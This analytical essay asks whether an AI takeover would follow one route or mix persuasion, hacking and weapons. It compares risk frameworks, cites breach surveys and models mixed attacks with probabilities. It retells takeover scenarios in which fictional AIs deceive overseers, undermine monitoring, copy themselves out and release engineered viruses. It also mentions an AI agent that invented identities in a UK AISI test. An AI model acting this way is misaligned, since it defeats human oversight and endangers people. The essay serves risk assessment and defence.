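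The measurements are narrower still. Google DeepMind (March 2026) measured how effective a model's manipulation was and how prone the model was to attempt it. The researchers recorded participants' attitudes, randomly assigned them to a comparison without AI or to a model with or without explicit steering, and then measured their attitudes again, along with what they did. This kind of experiment can show whether a model changes minds, but not whether the same model would notice, in the middle of an intrusion, that it needed an administrator's help.

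### The EU's four systemic risks

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives providers a way to show they comply with the EU's AI law. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, providers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. If any risk is unacceptable, the provider has to reduce it and assess again until all are acceptable.

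According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories must also develop risk scenarios for each systemic risk they identify. This extends the division to scenarios, but it only requires providers to consider each risk and does not predict that the risks will occur separately. A provider could comply with one scenario that appears under all four headings. It could also write a separate scenario for each heading and miss a case in which a model manipulates an employee to get the access it needs for a cyberattack.

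| List | What it mainly divides | What it implies about scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (2014) | Capabilities | An AI can use one ability to gain another |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | Capabilities to measure, and the safeguards they trigger | An autonomous cyberattack may need social engineering |
| Google DeepMind's framework (2026) | Capabilities to measure, with recommended security for each | Each domain has its own scenarios, but some abilities cut across domains |
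| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Risks that every provider must assess | Providers must write scenarios for each risk |

None of these sources claims that an AI would take over by a single route. That idea seems to come from mistaking a list of things to test for a list of things that might happen.

### Clymer's scenario

Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published the short story *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years* in February 2025. It is about an AI called U3, made by a fictional company called OpenEye. Clymer presents the story as his worst nightmare and says he doesn't expect progress to be so fast. The table outlines the story.

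| What happens | Kind of step | What depends on it later |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEye trains U3 and hands it much of the company's research | None of the three | U3 becomes capable enough for everything that follows |
| U3 hides its real aims from the people overseeing it | Human: staff are deceived | OpenEye goes on trusting U3 with important work |
| U3 undermines the systems that monitor it | Cyber | U3 can act inside the company without anyone noticing |
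| U3 gets copies of itself out of OpenEye's control | Cyber | U3 can prepare where its overseers can't see it |
| U3 helps to bring about a war between the United States and China through false information | Human: officials are deceived | Governments are weakened and distracted when the next attack comes |
| U3 releases biological weapons | Weapons | Too few people remain to resist |
| U3 controls what is left, including a small number of survivors | Outcome | Nothing further |

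Most of the steps in the story are deception and hacking, and the weapon comes near the end, after U3 has already escaped. A reader who classifies the story by what kills people will still call it a weapons scenario. Classifying Stuxnet by its main means caused the same difficulty.

The early steps depend on each other. U3's deception gives OpenEye no reason to look more closely at its own monitoring, and once U3 controls that monitoring, nobody is likely to discover the deception. Taking copies of U3 out would be exfiltration in ATT&CK, except that the attacker is also the stolen data.

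The published lists would put parts of this story under different headings. Google DeepMind would look for the first deception under stealth and misalignment. Its harmful manipulation category doesn't cover the deception of two governments, because Google DeepMind defines that category as misuse by people, and no person is misusing U3. OpenAI's long-range autonomy category fits better, because it covers a model that carries out a long attack unaided and manipulates people when it has to.

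Different defences also apply at different stages. Better monitoring at the company would help in the middle of the scenario, but not once copies of U3 are outside. Protection against disease could save many people even if U3 had succeeded at every earlier step. A government that classed the scenario as a weapons threat might invest only in disease protection, while one that classed it as a cyber threat might invest only in monitoring.

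The war may not be necessary. U3 might have won by releasing its weapon in peacetime, or it might have failed and looked for another way. We can't tell from the story whether any step is necessary, because U3 never has to try an alternative.

### Sable

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares tell a similar story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Both are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns against building superhuman AI. In the story, a company called Galvanic sets its new model, Sable, to work on famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Sable reasons in a form its developers can't read and develops aims they didn't intend. It then arranges its own thinking so that further training will preserve those aims. These steps deceive Galvanic's staff without Sable having to persuade anyone.

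Sable then gets copies of itself out of the company, which is a cyber step. With its own money and computing power, it can get people to act for it in the physical world, so the human step depends on the escape. Later it causes the release of an engineered virus that leaves survivors prone to cancer.

The virus kills many people, but its more important effect is that the survivors want AI to find treatments and replace the workers who have died. They give AI systems more computing power and more of the economy, much of which benefits Sable. In Clymer's story deception clears the way for a weapon, whereas here a weapon creates the need that leads people to hand over power. They do so for sensible reasons, without knowing who caused the need. Sable eventually becomes far more capable and no longer needs people.

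This scenario is harder to classify by its main means than Clymer's. "Weapons" describes the virus but not why Sable used it. "Persuasion" describes the handover of resources, although the main reason for the handover was the patients' own illness.

### Why the stories are weak evidence

In both scenarios, people, computers and a disease all play a part. The writers chose this mixture, so it isn't evidence that a real takeover would be mixed. Unlike a writer inventing a story, investigators of a real attack can find evidence that surprises them, as those at Bybit did after first suspecting the signers' own machines.

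Writers also have reasons to combine persuasion, cyberattacks and weapons in one scenario. A sceptical reader will ask why the company didn't switch the AI off or why the army didn't stop it, and the easiest reply is to add a step. A story written to persuade therefore tends to gain steps, whether or not a real AI would need them. Each added detail makes the story easier to picture but the exact sequence less probable.

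The two stories aren't independent evidence, either. Clymer, Yudkowsky and Soares work in a small field whose members read one another, and Bostrom's list of superpowers had been available to all of them for more than ten years.

Neither story is meant as a forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the ending is much easier to predict than the path, just as a beginner playing a chess champion can be sure of losing without knowing how. If they are right, Sable's exact steps hardly matter to the book's case, which depends on its arguments about why such an AI would have harmful aims and be able to pursue them.

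Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-writers claim more for *AI 2027*, a longer scenario published in April 2025. In a summary that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, they call it "our best guess", informed by trend extrapolations, wargames and expert feedback. Wargames improve modestly on pure invention, since other players choose some of the moves and can refuse to cooperate. But players can choose only moves they can imagine, and those who accept an invitation probably share many of the organisers' assumptions.

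Scenarios do have a narrower use. The writer has to say what each step is for, so a reader can dispute each one. A scenario can also reveal a case that a list of categories leaves out, as Clymer's does with a model that deceives governments without anyone misusing it.

### The case for a single route

The most plausible single-route scenario may be one in which people hand over power willingly. Suppose AI systems give better advice than human staff, first in companies and later in ministries and armies. Organisations that follow the advice do better, so cautious organisations come under pressure to follow it too. After some years, AI systems make most of the decisions that matter, and few people still know how to make them. If the systems turn out to have aims of their own, they already hold the power that an attacker would have had to seize.

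This needs no break-in or weapon. It may not need manipulation in the usual sense either, because the AI's advice could be excellent and everything it says about that advice true. People would be wrong only about what the AI will do later. The XZ Utils backdoor is a small precedent. After two years of useful work on the project, Jia Tan could add the backdoor without asking anybody.

Google DeepMind argues that manipulation works slowly, which makes persuasion less of a sudden danger. In this scenario, though, slowness helps the takeover, because no single event is alarming enough to make people stop. OpenAI's criteria would also cover the scenario in principle, since a harm can qualify if it is impossible to remedy, even if nobody feels it at once.

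A takeover, as defined here, means lasting control against human wishes, so power that people give willingly counts only if the AI keeps it after they want it back. The obvious objection is that the AI would then have to resist, which seems to require hacking or force. In one version of *AI 2027*, people entrust AI systems with more and more, and the AI finally kills them with a biological weapon. But the AI may not need to resist. If nobody else can run the power grid or the hospitals, taking them back could do more harm than any government would accept, and the AI would keep control by being indispensable. The strength of this reply depends on how much ability people would lose, which nobody knows.

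A decisive weapon could also make the other routes unimportant. Bostrom argues that a large enough technological lead would let one actor dominate all the rest. On this view, an AI with such a lead wouldn't need to persuade governments. Hacking and persuasion might still occur, but they wouldn't affect the result.

The hard part is getting the weapon. Somebody has to build it and probably test it, and a program running in a data centre can't do that physical work itself. Langner thought that even the makers of Stuxnet needed a test on real centrifuges. An AI would need laboratories, materials, and workers or robots, and would have to pay for them, deceive somebody or already be trusted with them. This route would therefore still begin with human or cyber steps.

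A defender of the single route can accept this and say that those steps are easy. If any of a thousand suppliers would do, and the workers need only carry out ordinary orders, recruiting them is little obstacle. Nobody had to persuade the contractors who probably carried Stuxnet into Natanz. On this view, only the design of the weapon would be hard, and if someone stopped one supplier, the AI would go to another.

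In a highly automated world, hacking alone might be enough for an AI takeover. Long technical intrusions do happen without deceiving employees at the target, as was apparently the case in the GTG-1002 campaign. An AI that gained control of a country's robots and data centres this way would have physical power without persuading anyone or building a weapon. But people directed the GTG-1002 campaign and obtained nothing but data, so it supports only the intrusion step of this scenario.

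In this stronger form, a "single route" takeover can contain several kinds of step, but only one kind is hard to replace. Clymer's story could then be a pure weapons scenario despite its deception and hacking, if U3 could have reached the weapon in many other ways. It could also be a cyber scenario, if escaping from OpenEye was the only hard part. Either reading fits the text, because Clymer didn't need to say how many other ways were open to U3.

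## What the cases have in common, where they differ, and whether separate routes hold up

Whether a takeover could succeed by one route depends on how easily the attacker could replace each step. We can't learn that from invented scenarios, but real attacks offer some evidence, and the table compares six of them. A technical substitute here means a way past the same obstacle that didn't need the person to cooperate.

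| Case | Stages with human steps | Kind of human step | Technical substitute | What stopped it, or could have |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2020 | Initial access; privilege escalation; the public's payments | Deceived employees, then a deceived public | None known for a login with account tools | Phishing-resistant logins would probably have stopped both rounds of calls; some exchanges blocked payments |
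| Salesforce customers, 2025 | Initial access and persistence, often in one approval; extortion | Deceived employees, then companies under pressure | Yes, since another group got the same kind of data with stolen tokens | A list of allowed apps; one victim noticed after about 10% of its data had gone |
| Bybit, 2025 | Initial access to Safe; privilege escalation at Bybit | A deceived developer, then signers who saw a false display | Likely for the developer, hard for the signers | Checking the transaction somewhere other than Safe's page |
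| Stuxnet, 2007 to 2010 | Delivery; hiding the sabotage | A recruited agent (reported), unwitting carriers, deceived operators | Self-spreading software could replace the agent, but somebody still had to carry it in | Inspecting every device that entered the plant |
| UK AISI test, 2026 | Initial access to a software project | Invented identities and false endorsements | The agent tried several and none worked | The maintainer refused |
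| GTG-1002, 2025 | None reported | None (the operators misled an AI model) | Not needed | Anthropic detected the campaign, after some break-ins |

In the five cases with a human step, the attacker targeted people who had something the attacker lacked, such as a support login, the right to approve an app, a signing key or a way into the building. Most of these people did something that was part of their job and were wrong about who would benefit, without having to change their minds about anything important. The work between the human steps was technical.

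An attack's success may depend more on what the targeted person could have noticed than on the attacker's skill with people. The agent in the UK AISI test failed against a maintainer who could read its code, while the hackers who robbed Bybit succeeded without ever contacting the signers.

In four of the six cases, it would have helped to check the request by some means the attacker didn't control, such as calling a known number, reading the transaction data a second time, or opening the code in an isolated environment. This check wouldn't have stopped a recruited insider, and nobody in the GTG-1002 campaign was in a position to make it.

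Early steps also seem easier to replace than later ones, because an organisation usually has many employees who can let an attacker in and far fewer who can move the money or change the controllers. But the evidence for this pattern comes mainly from the Twitter and Bybit cases, and the Salesforce callers often needed only one approval.

Six famous cases are also a poor guide to how often attacks involve manipulating people. Investigators and journalists write at length about large or strange attacks, and a deceived employee is more interesting to read about than an unpatched server. We have to use the yearly surveys to estimate frequency.

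### How intrusions begin, according to the 2026 surveys

Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the American telecoms company's yearly Data Breach Investigations Report, covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025, with data from almost a hundred contributors. The other large survey is based on investigations carried out in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response company. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, gives its main figures, and SecurityWeek reports the separate ranking for intrusions into cloud services.

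| First step the investigators could identify | Verizon | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, cloud cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a software flaw | 31% | 32% | 6% |
| Phishing (email only, for Mandiant) | 16% | 6% | 15% |
| Pretexting (Verizon) or voice phishing (Mandiant) | 6% | 11% | 23% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | Not given | 16% |
| Earlier compromise by another group | Not a category | 10% | Not given |
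| Compromise of a third party | Counted separately | Not given | 17% |
| Insiders | Left out | Not given | 14% |

Pretexting means deceiving someone through an invented scenario, usually in a live conversation. The rows match only roughly because the two companies define their categories differently.

Software flaws rank first in both surveys, at almost the same share. Attackers got in by deceiving someone in about 22% of the breaches in Verizon's ranking and 17% of Mandiant's intrusions. In the cloud cases, deception ranks above software flaws, and voice and email phishing together account for 38%. This is plausible, because customers of a cloud service have few servers to patch and the attacker mostly needs a login.

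The ranking depends heavily on the sample. According to Cisco Talos' *IR Trends Q1 2026* (2026), phishing was the most common way in during the first quarter of 2026, accounting for over a third of the cases where the team could determine how the attackers got in. These cases come from one response team over three months, so they don't refute the larger surveys. But Verizon's sample also changes from year to year. Its analysts now collect data in bulk on large extortion and espionage campaigns, and a single campaign that exploits one flaw at hundreds of companies would add hundreds of breaches to the top row. The rise in exploited flaws from 20% to 31% in a year may partly reflect this change in data collection.

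Changes in definitions also affect the figures. Credential abuse fell from 22% to 13%, but it would have been 16% if Verizon hadn't started to track pretexting as a separate way in. Some breaches that used to count as credential abuse now count as pretexting, although the attacks themselves are no different.

### What a count of first steps leaves out

Each of these rankings records one step per intrusion, the earliest that investigators can identify. The Twitter attack would appear as one case of pretexting, without the second round of calls, which gave the hackers the account tools. The theft from Bybit would probably count, from Bybit's side, as the compromise of a supplier, and neither deception in that case would then appear in the figures.

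Verizon reports that credential abuse is the first step in 13% of breaches but occurs at some point in 39%, so counting only first steps can miss many breaches that involve it. There is no such pair of figures for deception, so we can't say whether first-step counts understate it as much.

Another gap comes from the division of labour among criminals. Kutscher describes groups that gain access with malicious advertisements or with ClickFix, a trick that gets users to run harmful commands themselves, and then hand the access to a second group. The median time between first access and handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Investigators may record the second group's attack as starting with "prior compromise", which was the most common start of ransomware intrusions in 2025, at 30%. Some of these intrusions began with someone being deceived, which the label doesn't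 show.

The payment, the last human step of a ransomware attack, is also missing. Ransomware was involved in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's data. If nearly all of those came with a demand for money, attackers pressured somebody at the end of an attack about twice as often as they deceived somebody at the beginning. But 69% of the victims didn't pay, which is rather encouraging, since Katos and colleagues regard this step as indispensable to the attack.

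Verizon also reports that 62% of breaches involved a "human element", meaning that people contributed to them unintentionally. These contributions appear to include mistakes that no attacker induced, and they exclude the actions of recruited insiders, who act on purpose, so the figure is not the share of attacks that depend on manipulation. Recruited insiders would also be mostly missing from the ranking of first steps, because Verizon removes breaches caused by error or by misuse of legitimate access before ranking them.

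Still, the figures suggest that roughly a fifth to three fifths of the breaches depended on manipulating someone. The 22% that began with deception come to about a fifth of all the breaches, once we count those that Verizon removed. That is a lower limit, because deception can also come later. The 62% with a human element is roughly an upper limit, leaving aside recruited insiders and ransom payments. More than a third of the breaches had no human element on record, so purely technical intrusions like GTG-1002 are common.

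There are two reasons not to carry these shares over to an AI takeover. First, Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) defines a breach as a confirmed disclosure of data, so it wouldn't count sabotage such as Stuxnet's unless data also leaked. Second, the attackers were people, and a phone call takes a person much more time than scanning for unpatched servers. Kutscher writes that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. If an AI system could hold a thousand convincing conversations at once, deception might become the easier option.

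### A worked example with three stages

A small calculation shows why it matters whether the routes are treated separately. Suppose an attacker has to pass three stages, and at each one can deceive a person or use a technical method. Each option works with probability 0.3, and the chances are independent across options and stages.

An attacker who uses only deception succeeds with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, as does one who uses only technical methods. If an attacker tries each method for the whole attack, without switching partway, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.027)², or about 0.053.

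If the attacker can use either method at any stage, a stage holds only when both methods fail, which happens with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The attacker therefore passes each stage with probability 0.51 and all three with probability 0.51³, or about 0.133. This is about two and a half times the chance that at least one of the two pure attacks succeeds. In about 60% of the cases where the mixed attacker gets through, neither pure attack would have worked.

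Next, suppose the last stage has no technical route because a person has to approve something. The attacker's chance of success falls to 0.51 × 0.51 × 0.3, or about 0.078. The approval is now a binding step, and the defender has a choice.

| Situation | Chance that the attack succeeds |
|---|---|
| One pure route, deception or technical | 0.027 |
| At least one of the two pure routes | 0.053 |
| Either method at every stage | 0.133 |
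| Either method at first, a person's approval at the end | 0.078 |
| The same, with deception at the approval cut to 0.05 | 0.013 |
| The same, with the technical chance cut to 0.05 at the first two stages | 0.034 |

Making the approver hard to deceive reduces the risk by about five sixths. Making the first two stages technically secure, which probably costs more, reduces it by a little over half, because the attacker can still deceive people at those stages. A company that thinks of this as a cyberattack might well choose the second option.

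The benefit comes from the attacker having no substitute for deception, not just from a person being involved. Without the approval requirement, cutting deception's chance of success to 0.05 at one of the three stages lowers the attack's overall chance only from 0.133 to about 0.087, because the technical method still works there.

### What breaks the assumptions

Real attackers retry, as the Twitter hackers did with their calls. If an approver falls for one attempt in twenty, and the attacker can make ten independent attempts, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40. The whole attack then succeeds with probability of about 0.10, higher than the 0.078 for a single attempt before the improvement. A defence that makes each person harder to fool is therefore worth much less without a limit on the number of tries, such as a rule that one suspicious request blocks the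 next.

Skill isn't independent across stages either. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and pass each method with probability 0.5, while the other half pass with probability 0.1. The average is still 0.3, but the chance that at least one pure attack succeeds rises from 0.053 to about 0.118, and the mixed attack's chance rises from 0.133 to about 0.214. Nearly all the successes come from the skilled attackers. The mixed attack is still more likely to succeed, but its advantage falls from two and a half times to less than twice.

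Success at one stage can also depend on the method used at the previous one. The Bybit hackers could deceive the signers only because they had already changed Safe's page. Estimating the chance that an interleaved attack like this succeeds requires the chance of the second step given how the first one went, so it makes no sense to multiply separate success rates for deception and hacking.

The risk of detection reduces the advantage of mixing routes. If each failed deception alerts the defender half the time, and an alert ends the attack, an attacker who tries deception first and then a technical method passes a stage with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.405. The chance of passing every stage falls by half, from 0.133 to about 0.066, which is still more than double the chance of one pure route. One of the Salesforce thieves began with small test queries, possibly to avoid being noticed.

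Finally, the example gives both methods the same chance at every stage, which understates the gain from choosing the better method at each one. Suppose deception works with probability 0.6 at the first and last stages and 0.1 in the middle, while the technical method works with probability 0.1 at the first and last stages and 0.6 in the middle. Deception alone then succeeds with probability 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.036, and the technical method alone with probability 0.006. An attacker who makes only one attempt per stage but picks the better method each time succeeds with probability 0.216. The Bybit theft roughly followed this pattern, with people targeted at the first and last stages and cloud systems in the middle.

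### Risk models that put probabilities on ATT&CK steps

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) attempts this calculation with real-world estimates. The team, led by SaferAI, an organisation that works on managing AI risks, built nine models of attacks in which criminals or states use AI, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage in dollars.

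Murray and colleagues calculate an attack's probability of success from ATT&CK's tactics. They include a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack, then multiply the probabilities, each conditional on success at the tactic before it. Using conditional probabilities addresses one weakness of the three-stage example, because an attacker who gets through one stage may be more likely to get through the next.

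An attacker can combine techniques within a tactic in three ways. Under AND, all of them must succeed. Under OR, any one is enough and the attacker can try them all, as in the example (0.3 + 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51). Under CHOICE, any one is enough but the attacker can try only one. If every stage in the example worked by CHOICE, the mixed attacker would pass each with probability 0.3, no better than a pure attacker. So the gain from mixing in that example came from having a second try with a different method.

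Every tactic in such a model is necessary, but most are not binding, because the attacker can carry them out in several ways. A binding human step is a tactic whose only technique is to manipulate somebody.

The models can't yet find such steps, though. Murray and colleagues estimate how much AI helps an attacker from scores on two sets of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench. Neither tests social engineering, and the team found no suitable benchmark that does, so they assumed that hacking scores give some indication of how much AI helps with it too. This assumption is weak because an AI may be good at finding flaws and poor at winning trust, or the reverse.

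Three of their other simplifications matter for mixed attacks. Each model has a single attack path. The one for ransomware against small companies starts with a flaw in a public application, so it leaves out an attacker who fails there and then phones the help desk. For the most capable attackers, Murray and colleagues give Initial Access a single number because the methods vary so much or are unknown, and they don't estimate deception separately. They also don't ask experts how AI would change steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. This makes sense for measuring what AI adds, since it can add little to those steps. But an easy step can be the best place for a defence. Cutting the success rate of a call to the help desk from 0.85 to 0.05 would make the whole attack 17 times less likely to succeed, if the attacker had no other way through.

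The numerical results are tentative, and Murray and colleagues warn against using them for decisions. The estimated damage was higher with the best AI systems of late 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine models. It was lower in the other two, large-company ransomware and state espionage, which they attribute partly to how the estimates were made. Nine human experts gave estimates for only one of the models, and a language model playing five different experts supplied the rest. Where the two could be compared, the humans expected much larger increases than the language model did, in places more than ten times larger. One human expert's figure for an attacker with AI was a third of the starting value for an attacker without it.

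An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), used a similar chain of conditional probabilities, but its participants estimated only one of them. Even the later paper is some way from showing how likely any complete attack is, but readers who disagree with it can identify the particular number they dispute.

Unlike this method, the risk score that Guru and colleagues gave to 832 banned accounts adds its parts together. That suits their purpose, but a summed score can't show which step is binding, because it can stay high even when a necessary step is impossible.

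### The case for keeping the routes separate

It is practical to measure hacking and manipulation separately. An evaluator can test whether a model finds software flaws by giving it software to examine, and whether it changes people's minds by having it talk to them. Testing a full attack on real victims would be unethical, and a simulated attack is expensive and hard to interpret, as the UK AISI replays showed. Separate scores also let researchers see which ability is growing. The main gap at present is in measuring manipulation, for which Murray and colleagues had no benchmark to use. More separate measurement of manipulation would therefore help anyone who wants to model mixed attacks.

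Separate headings also make it easier to assign responsibility for each defence. One team can handle patching, another the help desk's procedures, and a different part of government dangerous biological materials. A programme against "mixed attacks" could easily end up with nobody in charge. The same reasoning may justify finer divisions than the usual three. Verizon's analysts separate phishing from pretexting because the defences differ. Employees can learn to check an email for warning signs, but a help desk needs rules about what its staff may do for a caller. Anyone responsible for "persuasion" as a whole would have to cover both, along with election propaganda.

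Separate routes are also a good approximation mathematically when an attacker is much better at one method than the other. Suppose an AI system succeeds at deception with probability 0.9 per stage and at hacking with probability 0.1. Deception alone gets it through three stages with probability 0.729, and adding the technical option raises this only to about 0.754. Anyone who believes the first dangerous AI will be far better at one ability than at the rest can reasonably plan around that ability. Current models don't obviously fit this picture. The model in the UK AISI test could both hack and invent reviewers, though neither worked against its real target.

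### The case against separate scenarios

Assessing scenarios separately underestimates the overall probability. In the three-stage example, an analyst who assesses a persuasion scenario and a cyber scenario and then combines them gets 0.053, when the real figure is 0.133. The error is proportionally larger when the approval is the last stage. The cyber scenario then has a probability of zero, because no technical method passes that stage, and the persuasion scenario has a probability of 0.027. The real figure is 0.078, almost three times as high.

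This becomes a practical problem when a regulator sets a separate limit for each type of attack. If the limit is a chance of 0.05, both scenarios pass at 0.027, even though the attacker's actual chance is more than two and a half times the limit. The published frameworks mostly set thresholds by capability in this way, which Murray and colleagues criticise for ignoring how capabilities interact. OpenAI partly accounts for such interaction by noting that an autonomous cyberattack may need social engineering.

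Separate scenarios also hide the steps that constrain an attack. The most useful fact about the Bybit theft is that the hackers had no easy way around the signatures, but an analyst who files the case under either cyber or persuasion has nowhere to record it.

Analysts who use separate scenarios can also write mixed ones, and the EU's code of practice, for instance, would allow it. In practice, people write the pure scenarios because there are few of them. There are eight ways to assign two methods to three stages, and six of them are mixed. With three methods and five stages there are 243 combinations, and nobody will write that many scenarios. Murray and colleagues had a related problem and gave up on drawing full trees of possible attack paths because experts couldn't estimate so many parameters.

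The remedy is probably to write one scenario as a series of obstacles, list the ways past each obstacle, and combine them there, as the SaferAI models do with OR, instead of listing every combination. Three obstacles with two methods each need six estimates instead of eight scenarios. Five obstacles with three methods each need 15 estimates. This is more work than using three headings, but still feasible.

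The undercount matters less if the attacker can't switch methods. A criminal who has bought one tool, or who works in a group that only makes phone calls, fits CHOICE better than OR. But criminals can switch by trading with each other, as the 22-second handovers show, and Murray and colleagues suggest linking their models in the same way, so that a model of groups that sell access feeds into a model of ransomware. An AI system with several abilities could switch without a partner. The assumption that the attacker sticks to one method is hardest to defend in takeover scenarios, where the hypothetical attacker is patient and good at many things.

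### Naming a route by its decisive step

One possible compromise is to keep the labels persuasion, cyber and weapons but name each scenario after its decisive step, the one with the fewest substitutes. This improves on the usual practice of naming it after the route that supplied most of the activity or caused the final harm, because neither the amount of activity nor the final harm shows which step the attacker couldn't replace.

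Classifying an attack by its decisive step works tolerably on some of the real cases. That step was a login with account tools at Twitter and the maintainer's approval in the UK AISI test. Both attacks would be classed as persuasion, which would correctly direct the defender to the person with the power to say yes.

The decisive step at Bybit was the signing, so the theft would also count as persuasion, although training the signers to resist persuasion would not have helped. "Approval" would be a better label because it refers to the power the attacker needed without specifying how the attacker got it.

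Other cases have no single decisive step. The phone calls to Salesforce customers looked indispensable until another group took the same kind of data with stolen tokens. GTG-1002 pursued about 30 targets and needed only some of them to have a usable flaw. Stuxnet has several candidates for the decisive step, from carrying the software in to testing it on real centrifuges. In the three-stage example without an approval, no step is decisive because all the stages are alike.

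A decisive step can also stop being decisive. In the version with the approval, the defender has cut the chance that deception succeeds there to 0.05. If the attacker then finds a technical way around the approval that works with probability 0.3, the chance of passing the last stage rises to about 0.335 and that of the whole attack to 0.087, slightly more than before the defender did anything. A company that had classified the threat as persuasion, and trained its approvers accordingly, would have no reason to look for a technical route.

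The compromise works even less well for takeover scenarios, because readers can pick different decisive steps in a story like Clymer's and so name it differently. In the scenario where people gradually hand over power to useful AI systems, the decisive step may be the point at which only those systems can run the power grid, which is not persuasion, hacking or the use of a weapon.

The compromise therefore works better as a question to ask of each scenario than as a way of sorting them. Evaluators could sometimes answer it by letting an AI agent attempt a complete simulated attack, then repeating the test with one ability switched off. In the version of the example that ends with an approval, removing deception lowers the chance of success from 0.078 to zero, while removing the technical methods lowers it to 0.027. That result would show that the attack can't succeed without deception, whatever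 share of the steps involves it. The answer would hold only for the simulated network and people, and a simulated approver may be much easier or harder to fool than a real one.
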